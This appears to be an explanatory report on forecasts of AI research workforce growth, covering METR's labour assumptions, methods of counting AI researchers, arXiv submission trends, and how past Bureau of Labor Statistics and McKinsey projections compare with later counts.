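# Forecasts of AI research workforce growth and their assumptions

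## What does a forecast of the AI research workforce consist of?

Many forecasts of AI progress include a smaller forecast of how many people will work on improving AI and how fast that number will grow. A typical example is in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The note forecasts when AI could do nearly all of AI research and development (R&D). One of its handful of inputs is the assumption that human research labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year.

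A complete workforce forecast specifies the population it covers, the starting headcount, the growth rate, and the date or ceiling at which growth slows. METR's note gives exact values for the growth rate and the slowdown date, but it defines the population only as "human labor" and gives no starting headcount. These gaps don't affect the model's results, because the note sets the pace of software progress in January 2026 at a fivefold gain per year. That figure already reflects the initial number of researchers, so the workforce affects the result only through its growth from then on. To compare the assumption with actual hiring, however, a reader would have to define the population and find a starting headcount.

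### Which people

The term "AI workforce" can cover people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose work AI may change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that common counting methods don't clearly separate these groups. The useful distinction for research forecasts is between everyone with AI skills, everyone who does AI research, and the research staff of the leading companies. These three groups differ in size by orders of magnitude.

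*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a data brief from the European think tank Interface, puts the global AI workforce at about 1.6 million people in September 2025, though its data cover little of China. That figure includes people who only know something about AI, as well as software developers and data scientists who never work on deep learning. In Germany, Interface found more than 75,000 software and data professionals, nearly 25,000 "AI-literate" people, and just over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers. Only this last group, about one in seven of the total, builds or studies modern AI systems.

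Counts of people who do AI research also differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The German figure is nearly three times Interface's count of researchers and engineers in Germany that year. Part of the gap is probably because the Stanford HAI data identify people by outputs such as papers and models, while Interface sorts them by their jobs. A hospital scientist who publishes on medical imaging could easily be in Stanford HAI's count but not Interface's.

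The research staff of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), are a far smaller group. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, refer to "thousands of researchers". Company headcount is an unreliable measure of this group because it includes everyone on the payroll. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related roles grew within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a lab triples its staff while researchers fall from half of the total to 40%, its research headcount grows only 2.4-fold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the same caution about the estimates they collect, which show total staff at frontier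 labs growing two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025.

A growth rate therefore applies only to the population it came from. Doubling every year is believable for a few thousand people at companies with fast-rising revenue, but for Interface's 1.6 million it would mean another 1.6 million entrants in twelve months.

### Stock, flow and compounding

A stock, such as headcount, is the number of people in a field on a given date. A flow is the number who enter or leave it over a period, through hiring, graduation, resignation or migration. Job postings are rather weak evidence about a flow because, as Epoch AI points out, a single listing can lead to one hire, ten or none.

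A stock can keep rising while the net flow into it shrinks sharply. In Stanford HAI's migration figures, the net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States, as a twelve-month rolling average, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so migration was still adding to the American stock, but much more slowly.

Forecasters usually express growth as a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A factor of 2x is a doubling, and 1.1x is growth of 10%. Because the factors multiply, small differences in a forecast can become large over several years. The table below applies METR's growth rates to an invented group of 1,000 researchers, under three assumptions about the slowdown.

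| Start of year | Slowdown in 2029 | Slowdown in 2030 | No slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2029 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2030 | 8,800 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2032 | 10,648 | 19,360 | 64,000 |

The columns are identical through 2029, so no one can tell from headcounts up to then which is right. Delaying the slowdown by one year raises every later figure by 82%, and removing it makes the 2032 figure six times as large. An error in the starting number matters much less. If the group started with 1,200 people, the true figures would be 20% above the table's in every year from 2026 to 2032. But if the true growth factor were 2.5x, the group would reach 15,625 by 2029, nearly double the number in the table.

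A slowdown would show up in hiring before it showed up in headcount. If 10% of staff leave each year, a group has to hire 4,400 people to grow from 4,000 to 8,000 during 2028, but only 1,600 to grow from 8,000 to 8,800 during 2029. Hiring falls by almost two thirds while the workforce still grows.

Growth has to slow eventually. A group of 1,000 that doubles every year passes one million after ten years, which is nearly the size of the whole AI workforce on Interface's loose definition. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model that METR's note simplifies, lists recruiting pipelines among the limits that could soon slow AI progress, along with chip production, investment and energy. It is much harder to predict when growth will slow, and the year 2029 in METR's note is a judgement call.

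### Why models of AI progress need the number

Software progress means improvement in algorithms and training methods. Researchers measure it by how much less compute (computing power) a developer needs to reach the same performance. Software progress has been fast in recent years, but the number of people working on it has also grown fast. A forecaster who simply extends the software trend implicitly assumes that the research behind it will keep growing too.

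To make that assumption explicit, modellers borrow an equation from economics, the semi-endogenous growth model, also called the Jones model after the economist Charles Jones. In this model progress comes from research, and each further step takes more research than the last. Without the terms for AI's own contribution, METR's version is:

S′ = R · S^(1−β), where R = L^α · C^ζ

S is software efficiency, so when S doubles, the same result takes half the compute. S′ is the speed at which S rises. R is research input, which combines human research labour (L) with compute (C). The exponents α and ζ set how strongly R responds to labour and compute, respectively. The exponent β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

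Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, S′/S = R/S^β. If R stays constant and β is above zero, this rate falls as S rises. R has to grow in proportion to S^β to keep the rate steady. If β is 0.5, for instance, research input must double each time software efficiency quadruples. Cunningham and colleagues note the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

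Modellers also use the size of the workforce at an earlier stage, to estimate how productive research has been. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, the return to research equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One estimate they cite is that efficiency in the pretraining stage of language models triples each year. At that rate, the return is about 1.6 (log 3 / log 2) if research effort, meaning people and compute together, doubles each year, and 1 if effort also triples. Understating past workforce growth therefore makes research look more productive than it was, and this error carries over into the forecast.

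Doubling the number of researchers multiplies research input, R, by 2^α. The ranges in METR's note imply that α is between roughly 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling the number of researchers with the same compute would raise R by only about 7% to 27%.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why doubling research effort can less than double progress. In manufacturing, twice the labour, land and machines can always produce twice the goods, because a second factory can copy the first. But two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy of an idea adds almost nothing. Some research steps also have to wait for others, since engineers must see how one change performs before they can design the next. Economists call the duplication "stepping on toes", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence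 Explosion* (2026) includes a parameter for it. When the parameter is below 1, doubling research less than doubles the rate of progress.

However, crowding explains only part of METR's low α. The exponents on researchers and compute add up to between 0.8 and 1, so doubling both would raise research input by 74% to 100%. When only the number of researchers doubles, most of the shortfall comes from more people sharing the same chips for their experiments.

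The historical evidence for an exponent below 1 is weaker than the intuition. Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI, and arrive at an exponent on labour of 1.40. At that exponent, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. There are good reasons to doubt this figure. Compute was growing rapidly over the same period, and Chan and colleagues warn that this can make the returns to research look higher than they are. The estimate also depends on whom is counted as labour. It uses the number of distinct authors who published in each subfield, and the exponent could be higher or lower if neighbouring fields that also contributed grew at a different rate.

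### Timelines models and takeoff models

A timelines model forecasts when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A takeoff model forecasts how fast capabilities will rise once AI systems do much of the research. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* covers both. It forecasts progress from the present to an AI that can replace a lab's entire coding staff, then to one that makes human researchers obsolete, and finally to superintelligence. METR's note presents a timelines model and omits the later stages.

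Human headcount matters differently in timelines and takeoff models. In a timelines model, people still do much of the work, so L affects progress every year up to the forecast date. After full automation, a few thousand more people would make little difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems. Takeoff models still use past headcount, because their estimates of research productivity come from years when humans did nearly all the research.

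### Projections and assumptions

A government statistician's ten-year outlook for an occupation is a claim about jobs, and so is a company's announcement of how many people it plans to employ. Readers can check either claim on the forecast date by counting the same kind of staff that the claim covers.

The doubling in METR's note has a different purpose. The note describes its parameter values as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and asking around. It gives ranges for several of them but only one path for labour. Hiring data can show that this path is wrong, but the error matters to the forecast only to the extent that changing the path changes the output.

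Suppose a planner expects research staff to double each year for three years, from 1,000 people to 8,000, but staff grow only 1.5x a year. The planner would end up with 3,375 people, less than half the forecast. In METR's equation, with α at 0.2 and compute unchanged, the same shortfall lowers research input at the end of the three years by about 16%.

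## How are AI researchers counted, and how many are there?

AI research has no professional register, licence or required degree, so counts of AI researchers rely on proxies such as papers, online profiles or job titles. CSET's *US AI Workforce* attributes the "hugely varying estimates" of the global total to the lack of an accepted definition of an AI expert. The choice of proxy also affects whether a count is too high or too low.

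### Authors of research papers

To count authors, a researcher chooses a set of conferences and a year, collects the names on every accepted paper, and counts each person once. Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI software, did this for its yearly talent reports. It found that 22,400 people published at least one paper across 21 leading conferences in 2018 (VentureBeat, 2019). That was 19% more than in 2017 and 36% more than in 2015, an average increase of about 11% a year since 2015.

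A paper is reasonable evidence that someone did some research, but counting people by their papers misses those who publish outside the venues counted or not at all. TechHQ reports in *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* that Element AI acknowledged the method might leave out private labs, think tanks and independent researchers. The method also overcounts, because it counts a student who helped with one paper, or a co-author whose own field is medicine, the same as a full-time researcher.

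Counting the authors of papers can distort estimates of how fast company research staff is growing, as well as how large it is. In *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative found that five companies together had 27% more machine-learning researchers in June 2020 than a year earlier, while the American industry's AI publications did not increase. A count of authors would have missed most of that hiring.

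### Self-described skills

The 27% figure comes from LinkedIn data. The analysts searched for people who listed machine learning among their skills, kept those in research jobs, and compared the totals a year apart. Other analyses of LinkedIn data use broader criteria. For example, the hiring index in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) is based on members who list any AI skill.

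Element AI's 2018 search was much stricter. It counted only people whose profiles showed a PhD, mentioned AI and a technical term such as deep learning or computer vision, and included experience with programming tools such as Python or TensorFlow. About 22,000 people met these criteria, and some 3,000 of them were looking for work.

The count was also filtered by PhD date, but press accounts of the filter conflict. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) reports that it included only PhDs earned since 2015, while BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reports that it included only those earned no later than 2015. Without the filter, the total rose fourfold, to as many as 90,000. IndustryWeek's version fits that increase better, because BetaKit's would mean that about three quarters of the qualified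 people had finished their doctorates in little more than two years.

Counts based on LinkedIn profiles are too high where people overstate their expertise and too low where few people use the site. Element AI acknowledged that its method was biased toward Western, English-language sources and might not work for China or Japan.

Growth rates from profiles need even more caution, because someone who has built statistical models for ten years looks like a new entrant after adding "deep learning" to a profile, even if the job hasn't changed. Element AI (2019) reported that the number of self-identified AI specialists rose 66% in about a year, from 22,064 to 36,524, while the number of authors at the leading conferences rose 19%. Industry may have grown faster than academic publishing, but some of the difference is probably due to people relabelling work they already did.

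### The early worldwide counts

The first attempts at a global total came out within about two years of one another and disagreed wildly.

| Date of count | Who counted | Whom they counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Element AI | People active at academic AI conferences in the past seven years | Under 10,000 |
| End of 2017 | Tsinghua University | "AI talent" | About 205,000 |
| December 2017 | Tencent Research Institute | "AI researchers and practitioners" | 200,000–300,000 |
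| February 2018 | Element AI | Researchers publishing and presenting at conferences | About 5,000 |
| February 2018 | Element AI | PhD holders with AI skills on LinkedIn, with the date filter | 22,064 |
| February 2018 | Element AI | The same group without the date filter | Up to 90,000 |
| 2018 | Element AI | Authors at 21 leading conferences | 22,400 |
| Early 2019 | Element AI | Self-identified AI specialists online | 36,524 |

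The Tsinghua total is calculated from the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US*, which puts China's AI talent at 18,232 people, or 8.9% of the world total.

Tencent's upper figure of 300,000 is 60 times Element AI's smallest, and different definitions can explain most of the gap. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, included "practitioners", which can mean anyone who applies AI at work. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, Tencent placed about a third of the 300,000 in 367 universities. In the same report, it thought that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research, which is less than 1/300 of its upper figure.

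Tencent explained little of how it reached its number. In *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide*, Slashdot quotes a passage from The Verge that calls the figures "unavoidably speculative". The companies that made the counts also had commercial interests. Tencent wrote its report with a recruitment website, and IndustryWeek pointed out that Element AI's services would look more attractive to customers who believed they could never hire their own experts. Jean-François Gagné, Element AI's chief executive, said the aim was to get governments and universities to train more people.

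Element AI's reports also show how a change in method can look like growth. Their count of people at the cutting edge of research more than quadrupled, from about 5,000 in the 2018 edition to 22,400 in the 2019 edition, but Element AI had expanded its survey from three conferences to 21. Across those 21 conferences, growth was the 19% already mentioned.

For the next edition, Element AI (2020) changed its method again, replacing conferences with arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication. It argued that conferences understate the field's growth because they have limited seats. It also added machine-learning engineers, technical implementation staff and data architects to its industry count. But it found that few people in the AI industry do fundamental research, so most people in these new categories were probably not researchers in the sense that matters to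 a model of AI progress.

### Official occupational statistics

National statistics offices ask employers how many people they have in each occupation on a fixed list. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list has no entry for AI researchers. The nearest one, "computer and information research scientists", includes people who work on databases or cryptography rather than AI. It excludes computer science professors and any AI researchers whose employers report them as "software developers" or "data scientists", because those are separate occupations on the list.

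These statistics describe paid jobs, so nobody can enter the count by editing a profile. But the category is too broad to show the number of AI researchers, and it misses many of them. The figures also lag, because the Bureau pools about three years of survey responses for each estimate. If a small occupation doubled every year, the pooled figure would be well below the true one.

### Hand counts of organisations

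In a small enough field, one person can list all the employers and estimate how many researchers each has. Someone has done this for AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, publishing a first count in 2022 and an update in September 2025. The compiler searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then used each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications to make an educated guess at the number of full-time equivalents working on safety. The 2022 count gave about 300 people in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. The 2025 update gave about 600 and 500, respectively.

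Comparing the two totals gives annual growth of 26% for technical staff and 40% for the whole field. Both rates are suspect because the second count included organisations that the first had missed, some of which had existed for years. The compiler's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, comes from a curve fitted to one list of organisations over 2010–2025. This avoids mixing two lists, but it counts each organisation's present staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, are counted from 2010. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low.

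The total is probably too low, because many people do safety research in university departments or companies that don't use the label. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, 10 technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Other entries are too high. The list credits a Cambridge centre with 25 people, but the centre works on many subjects, and a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Outsiders can check and correct each line of a hand count, which they could not do with Tencent's figure of 300,000.

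### Commercial databases and the newest counts

The newest large count comes from Zeki, a talent-data company whose figures Stanford HAI published in its 2026 report. Zeki looks for people with observable AI outputs, such as research papers, data repositories and new models, and assigns them to countries. It lists about 523,000 people across 21 countries, 42% of them in the United States. The United States, India and Germany have the most, followed by the United Kingdom with 34,370, Canada with 31,450 and France with 18,820. The charts call these people "top" AI authors and inventors, which overstates how selective the count is.

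Zeki's data leave out China. Stanford HAI reports that China leads the world in AI publications and received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, so the global number on Zeki's definition must be well above 523,000.

The definition is broad for the countries the count does cover. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialities, so the count includes many people who apply AI to other sciences. Most of those counted don't have a doctorate. The share who do is 42% in the United States and about 19% in India. Applying Element AI's old PhD requirement would cut the American total from 220,520 to about 93,000 and India's from 50,460 to a little over 9,000.

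Interface's figures allow a rough cross-check, since about one in seven of the people it counts in Germany are researchers or engineers. If that share held everywhere, Interface's worldwide total of 1.6 million would include about 230,000 researchers and engineers, but Germany may well be untypical. The number of people outside China who do AI research or build modern AI systems is probably between 200,000 and 600,000, depending mostly on whether scientists who use AI in other fields count. The frontier labs employ a few thousand researchers, about 1% of that number.

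These totals cannot be compared with the early ones to calculate a growth rate, because they count different groups of people. Going from Element AI's 22,064 in 2018 to Zeki's 523,000 in 2025 would imply growth of 57% a year, while starting from Tencent's 300,000 would imply about 8%.

Zeki's database also tracks moves between countries. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year. Other countries did not obviously gain. In 2025 the net flow was −16.9 for India, −7.1 for Canada and −2.4 for Germany.

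Migration explains little of the growth in the American total. If Stanford HAI's rolling averages are monthly numbers, even the 2022 peak of 324.6 comes to about 3,900 people a year, less than 2% of the 2025 total. Most additions must be people already in the country who publish a first paper or release a first model. Some will have arrived earlier as students, so a fall in migration could still reduce the count some years later.

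### Why papers have become a worse guide to people

Counting authors works only if the relationship between the number of researchers and the number of papers stays fairly steady, and AI writing tools have made it less steady. arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a statement on arXiv's blog (Boboris, 2026). That is growth of about 10% a year. In September 2026 it received 40,363, nearly double the number two years earlier, or growth of about 40% a year.

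The number of scientists is very unlikely to have started growing four times as fast. Boboris attributes the change to higher output per person. Submissions per author per month are rising sharply at repositories, partly because AI tools make parts of research faster and easier. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers.

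Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. It describes the cap as a stopgap while it works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. Submissions still set another record in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The distortion is largest in AI. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault gives the sixfold rise for all of computer science, but Avasthi's version is probably right, because computer science already had so many submissions that arXiv's total could hardly have included such an increase. Anyone who used AI-category papers as a proxy for researchers would conclude that the number of researchers was growing about 2.4x a year.

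Counting distinct authors instead of papers removes part of the problem, because someone who posts ten papers still counts once. But AI tools also make a first paper easier to write, which adds new names. Changes to arXiv's rules can lower the count by keeping some people off the site, without changing how many do research. Gault reports that arXiv restricted review and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an established one in January 2026, and in May announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. The monthly cap on submissions may instead add names, if prolific groups start to divide submissions among co-authors.

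Some estimates of research productivity, such as Chan and colleagues' exponent on labour, rely on counts of distinct authors. If AI tools inflated these counts, extending the series through 2026 would make research look less productive than it was.

The work of the leading companies has also become harder to see from outside. Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 87 to industry and one to academia. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. A count of authors can therefore rise quickly because of people on the edge of the field, while still missing researchers at the leading companies.

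Few growth rates therefore compare the same kind of people by the same method over time. Conference authors grew 11% a year, AI safety staff 21% a year, and machine-learning researchers at five companies 27% in one year. The 66% rise in self-identified specialists is an outlier, and it is the figure that could most easily reflect people relabelling themselves. None of these groups is close to doubling each year, so if the doubling in METR's note is right, it must describe a much narrower group than the whole field.

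| Method | Population covered | Latest figure | Growth rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | People with a paper at any of 21 leading AI conferences | 22,400 in 2018 | 11% a year, 2015–2018 | Misses unpublished research at companies |
| arXiv submissions | Papers in all subjects | 42,152 in October 2026 | About 40% a year, 2024–2026 | AI tools raise the number of papers per person |
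| Online profiles | Self-identified AI specialists | 36,524 in early 2019 | 66% in about a year | People relabel themselves; weak coverage of China and Japan |
| Commercial database | People with observable AI outputs in 21 countries | About 523,000 in 2025 | No worldwide rate | Leaves out China; includes people who apply AI in other sciences |
| Official occupational statistics | Employees in a broad computing-research category | No separate count of AI researchers | None for AI researchers | Mixes AI with other computing; reacts slowly |
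| Hand count of organisations | Technical AI safety staff | About 600 in 2025 | 21% a year, 2010–2025 | Misses people outside organisations with a safety label |

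## What have talent reports and official statisticians projected, and were they right?

Official statisticians and consultancies projected demand for technical workers long before anyone modelled AI progress, and some of their projections are now old enough to check. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has the longest record, projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. Its closest category to AI researchers is computer and information research scientists. Consultancies usually project a shortage instead, which is the number of jobs they expect minus the number of qualified people they expect to fill them.

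### How the Bureau builds a projection

The Bureau works down from the whole economy to single occupations. Its economists first project the labour force and the economy (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, in the *Monthly Labor Review*). They use these projections to derive each industry's output and employment. They then divide each industry's jobs among occupations using staffing patterns, the share of an industry's jobs that each occupation holds. Analysts raise or lower a share when they have evidence that the industry will need more or fewer workers in that occupation.

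Suppose an industry employs a million people, of whom 0.5%, or 5,000, are research scientists. If the Bureau expects the industry to grow 10% and the scientists' share to rise to 0.6%, it projects 6,600 scientists, an increase of 32%. If it expected the share to stay at 0.5%, it would project 5,500. For a small, specialised occupation, an analyst's judgement about the share can therefore matter more than the industry's expected growth.

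The Bureau assumes full employment in the final year and ties the demand for labour to the supply, so its projections can't show an overall labour shortage. It says they describe what would happen if its assumptions held and are not forecasts. But students, colleges and state agencies use them to decide what to study and what to fund, so their accuracy still matters.

The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, treats AI cautiously and assumes that productivity and technology will advance at their historical pace. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected number of jobs wouldn't change, because the projections assume full employment and the whole gain would become extra output. Uneven gains would move jobs between industries, but the Bureau says it has no data to estimate them with.

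The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for individual occupations to account for AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, its analysts review published research, interview experts and then study the occupations that look most exposed. Most of the adjustments are in computing, arts and media, business administration and legal services. In the 2024–34 edition, *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment* lists procurement clerks and customer service representatives among the occupations that the Bureau expects to shrink. In its published reasons for the research scientist projection, the Bureau mentions AI only as a source of work, because people are needed to develop it.

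The Bureau warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. Forecasts of automated AI research describe such an advance. The Bureau's modest growth rates are therefore not evidence against those forecasts, because the Bureau assumes that no such advance will happen.

### Four projections that can be scored

The table gives the projected growth for computer and information research scientists in 14 editions, with the later count where one is available.

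| Edition | Jobs at start | Jobs projected | Projected growth | Jobs counted in final year | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 22,000 | 28,000 | 25.6% | 25,600 | 16% |
| 2006–16 | 25,000 | 31,000 | 21.5% | 27,900 | 12% |
| 2008–18 | 28,900 | 35,900 | 24.2% | 31,700 | 10% |
| 2010–20 | 28,200 | 33,500 | 19% | – | – |
| 2012–22 | – | – | 15% | – | – |
| 2014–24 | 25,600 | 28,300 | 10.5% | 40,300 | 57% |
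| 2016–26 | 27,900 | 33,200 | 19.2% | – | – |
| 2018–28 | 31,700 | 37,000 | 16.7% | – | – |
| 2019–29 | – | – | 15% | – | – |
| 2021–31 | – | – | 21% | – | – |
| 2022–32 | – | – | 23% | – | – |
| 2023–33 | – | – | 25.6% | – | – |
| 2024–34 | 40,300 | 48,300 | 20% | – | – |
| 2025–35 | about 38,500 | about 46,900 | 21.8% | – | – |

The figures for 2006–16, 2008–18, 2010–20, 2023–33 and 2024–34 come from the Bureau's own publications. The National Science Board, which publishes statistics on American science, reprinted the projections beginning in 2004, 2014 and 2016 in its 2008, 2018 and 2019 volumes. The other percentages come from educational and careers websites that copy the Bureau's text: *Career Research* for 2012–22, World Possible for what appears to be 2018–28, Career Cornerstone's *Career Path Forecast* for 2019–29, Truity's *Computer or Information Research Scientist* for 2021–31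 and CareerFitter's *Computer and Information Research Scientist* for 2022–32.

The three oldest editions were too high, by 9%, 11% and 13% of the later count. The 2014–24 edition was much too low. The Bureau expected 2,700 new jobs, but the occupation gained 14,700 in a decade that included the rise of deep learning and ChatGPT. Even at the highest growth rate in the table, 25.6%, the 2014 count would have reached only about 32,200.

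The Bureau thus projected its lowest growth rate just before the fastest growth on record. Its count had fallen from 28,900 in 2008 to 25,600 in 2014, and it projected slow growth from there. Its projected rates rose as the count recovered. Methods that carry past relationships forward naturally have this weakness, and it is worst at turning points, when a forecast would be most useful.

The scores are rough because the counts are noisy. The Bureau's wage survey found 28,720 research scientists in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and 26,610 in the May 2008 edition, a 7% fall. Both estimates had standard errors above 3%. The Bureau also revised its occupation codes in 2010 and 2018. Noise and reclassification could explain a good part of the early errors, but are unlikely to explain why the 2024 count was 42% above the projection.

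The 2016–26 edition will almost certainly prove too low as well, since the 2024 count was already 21% above the level it projected for 2026. The count has since fallen. FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026) reports a newer projection of 8,400 additional jobs, or 21.8% growth. That implies a starting count of about 38,500, which is 1,800 fewer than a year earlier. The wage survey's count also fell, from 38,480 in 2024, according to a Trade Colleges profile of the occupation, to 37,200 in 2025, according to MyMajors' *Computer and Information Research Scientists*. The occupation therefore seems to have shrunk while AI companies were hiring quickly. Federal agencies employed 29% of these workers in 2024 and software publishers only 6%, so a modest cut in government research could outweigh a lot of hiring at AI companies.

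The Bureau also projects job openings, which readers can mistake for job growth. It expects about 3,200 openings a year in this occupation for 2024–34, but only about 790 of them are new jobs. The rest replace people who retire or change occupation.

### How accurate is the Bureau in general?

The Bureau regularly evaluates its old projections. Its analysts got the direction of change right 82% of the time for 2004–14, 78% for 2008–18, 77% for 2012–22 and 86% in the *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24. Because most occupations grow, these scores are less impressive than they sound. Of the 22 major occupational groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so a forecaster who expected growth everywhere would have been right about 82% of the groups.

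The Bureau has been less accurate about the size of changes, and its projections have usually been too low. It projected average growth of 10.8% for 2012–22 and 6.5% for 2014–24, but actual growth was 13.2% and 12.9%. It attributes the second miss to recovery and expansion after the Great Recession and the pandemic. Even before these events, Bureau economist Veneri (1997) found its projections for 1995 "too conservative", with employment too low in six of nine major groups. For research scientists, however, faster growth across the economy explains only about 6 of the 46 percentage points between the projected growth of 10.5% and the actual 57%.

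A harder test compares each occupation's projected and actual share of all jobs, which removes the effect of overall growth. The Bureau compares its projections with a "naïve model" in which every share stays the same. For 2014–24, the Bureau's total error across detailed occupations was 19.6, about 7% lower than the naïve model's 21.1, and its projections were closer for 475 of 820 occupations. Its detailed research on occupations therefore made the projections only slightly more accurate.

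The National Science Board's *Projected Growth of Employment in S&E Occupations* (2018) cites an average error of 17.6% in the Bureau's 1996 projections for 2006, which is a reasonable error to expect for a single occupation. The three early misses for research scientists were ordinary by that standard, but the 2014–24 projection was unusually inaccurate, at 30% below the final count.

New technical occupations seem especially hard to project. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the Bureau often gets the direction right but understates the change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In Heppner's most extreme example, the number of data scientists grew 553% against a projection of 23%. Some of that growth must be relabelling, since data scientists first received their own occupation code in the 2018 revision, but relabelling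 alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Why shortage forecasts tend to find a shortage

Forecasters typically predict a shortage by extending a trend in job postings to estimate demand, counting current workers and expected graduates to estimate supply, and taking the difference. This calculation holds wages fixed. In practice, pay rises when skilled people are scarce, and higher pay narrows the gap because some employers manage with fewer of them and people from neighbouring fields retrain.

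With wages held fixed, any difference between the growth rates of demand and supply eventually produces a large gap. Suppose 100,000 jobs exist today, all filled. If demand grows 21% a year and supply 12%, after five years there will be about 259,000 jobs and 176,000 people to fill them, so 32% of the jobs will appear empty. That figure reflects little about the labour market beyond the two growth rates the forecaster chose. The demand rate is also unreliable if it comes from job postings, which are a weak guide to hiring.

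The best-known forecast of this type whose target date has passed came from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy McKinsey's research arm. In 2011 it projected that the United States would have 140,000 to 190,000 unfilled positions for people with "deep analytical talent" by 2018. TIBCO's *Critical Shortage Of "Data Geek" Talent Predicted By 2018* describes these people as having advanced training in statistics or machine learning and being able to analyse large data sets. McKinsey also expected a shortage of 1.5 million managers and analysts able to use the results.

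TIBCO puts the gap at 50–60% and the 2008 workforce at about 156,000. If the gap is a percentage of supply, McKinsey expected roughly 300,000 qualified people for 440,000 to 490,000 jobs in 2018. Supply would then have grown about 7% a year and demand 11–12%, and the whole shortage depends on that difference compounded over ten years.

Employment is easier to check than demand, because nobody can count the people employers would have hired in 2018 if more had been available. Four of the Bureau's occupations fit McKinsey's description fairly well: computer research scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and operations research analysts, who use mathematics to improve how organisations run. Together they grew from 117,400 jobs in 2008 to 182,200 in 2016, or 5.6% a year. The 2016 total was already well above the Bureau's projection of 141,900 by 2018. The growth rate was somewhat below that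 of McKinsey's supply path and about half that of its demand path.

This result alone doesn't refute McKinsey, because in a real shortage employment could grow only as fast as the supply of workers, and the excess demand would raise pay instead. *The U.S. Science and Engineering Workforce* (2014), a Congressional Research Service report, lists employment growth, wage growth and unemployment rates as the main indicators economists use to test claims of a shortage. According to the 2017 edition, science and engineering employment grew 2.9% a year from 2012 to 2016, compared with 1.9% for all US employment, which indicates healthy demand but not clearly a shortage.

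The evidence on pay is less favourable to McKinsey. The Bureau reported at the time that many companies had difficulty finding enough computer research scientists. Yet the scientists' median pay rose only from $100,660 in May 2010 to $102,190 in May 2012, a 1.5% increase that was less than inflation. By May 2024 it was $140,910, having risen about 2.4% a year since 2010, roughly as fast as consumer prices. This is only one occupation within McKinsey's group, but a shortage of machine-learning skills should have shown up in its pay.

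McKinsey was right that demand for analysts would grow strongly. The United States had 245,900 data scientists by 2024, according to WageDex's *Career Outlook*, and McKinsey's expectation for that occupation was much more accurate than the Bureau's. But there is little sign that more than 140,000 positions were unfilled in 2018.

### Bain's forecast for 2027

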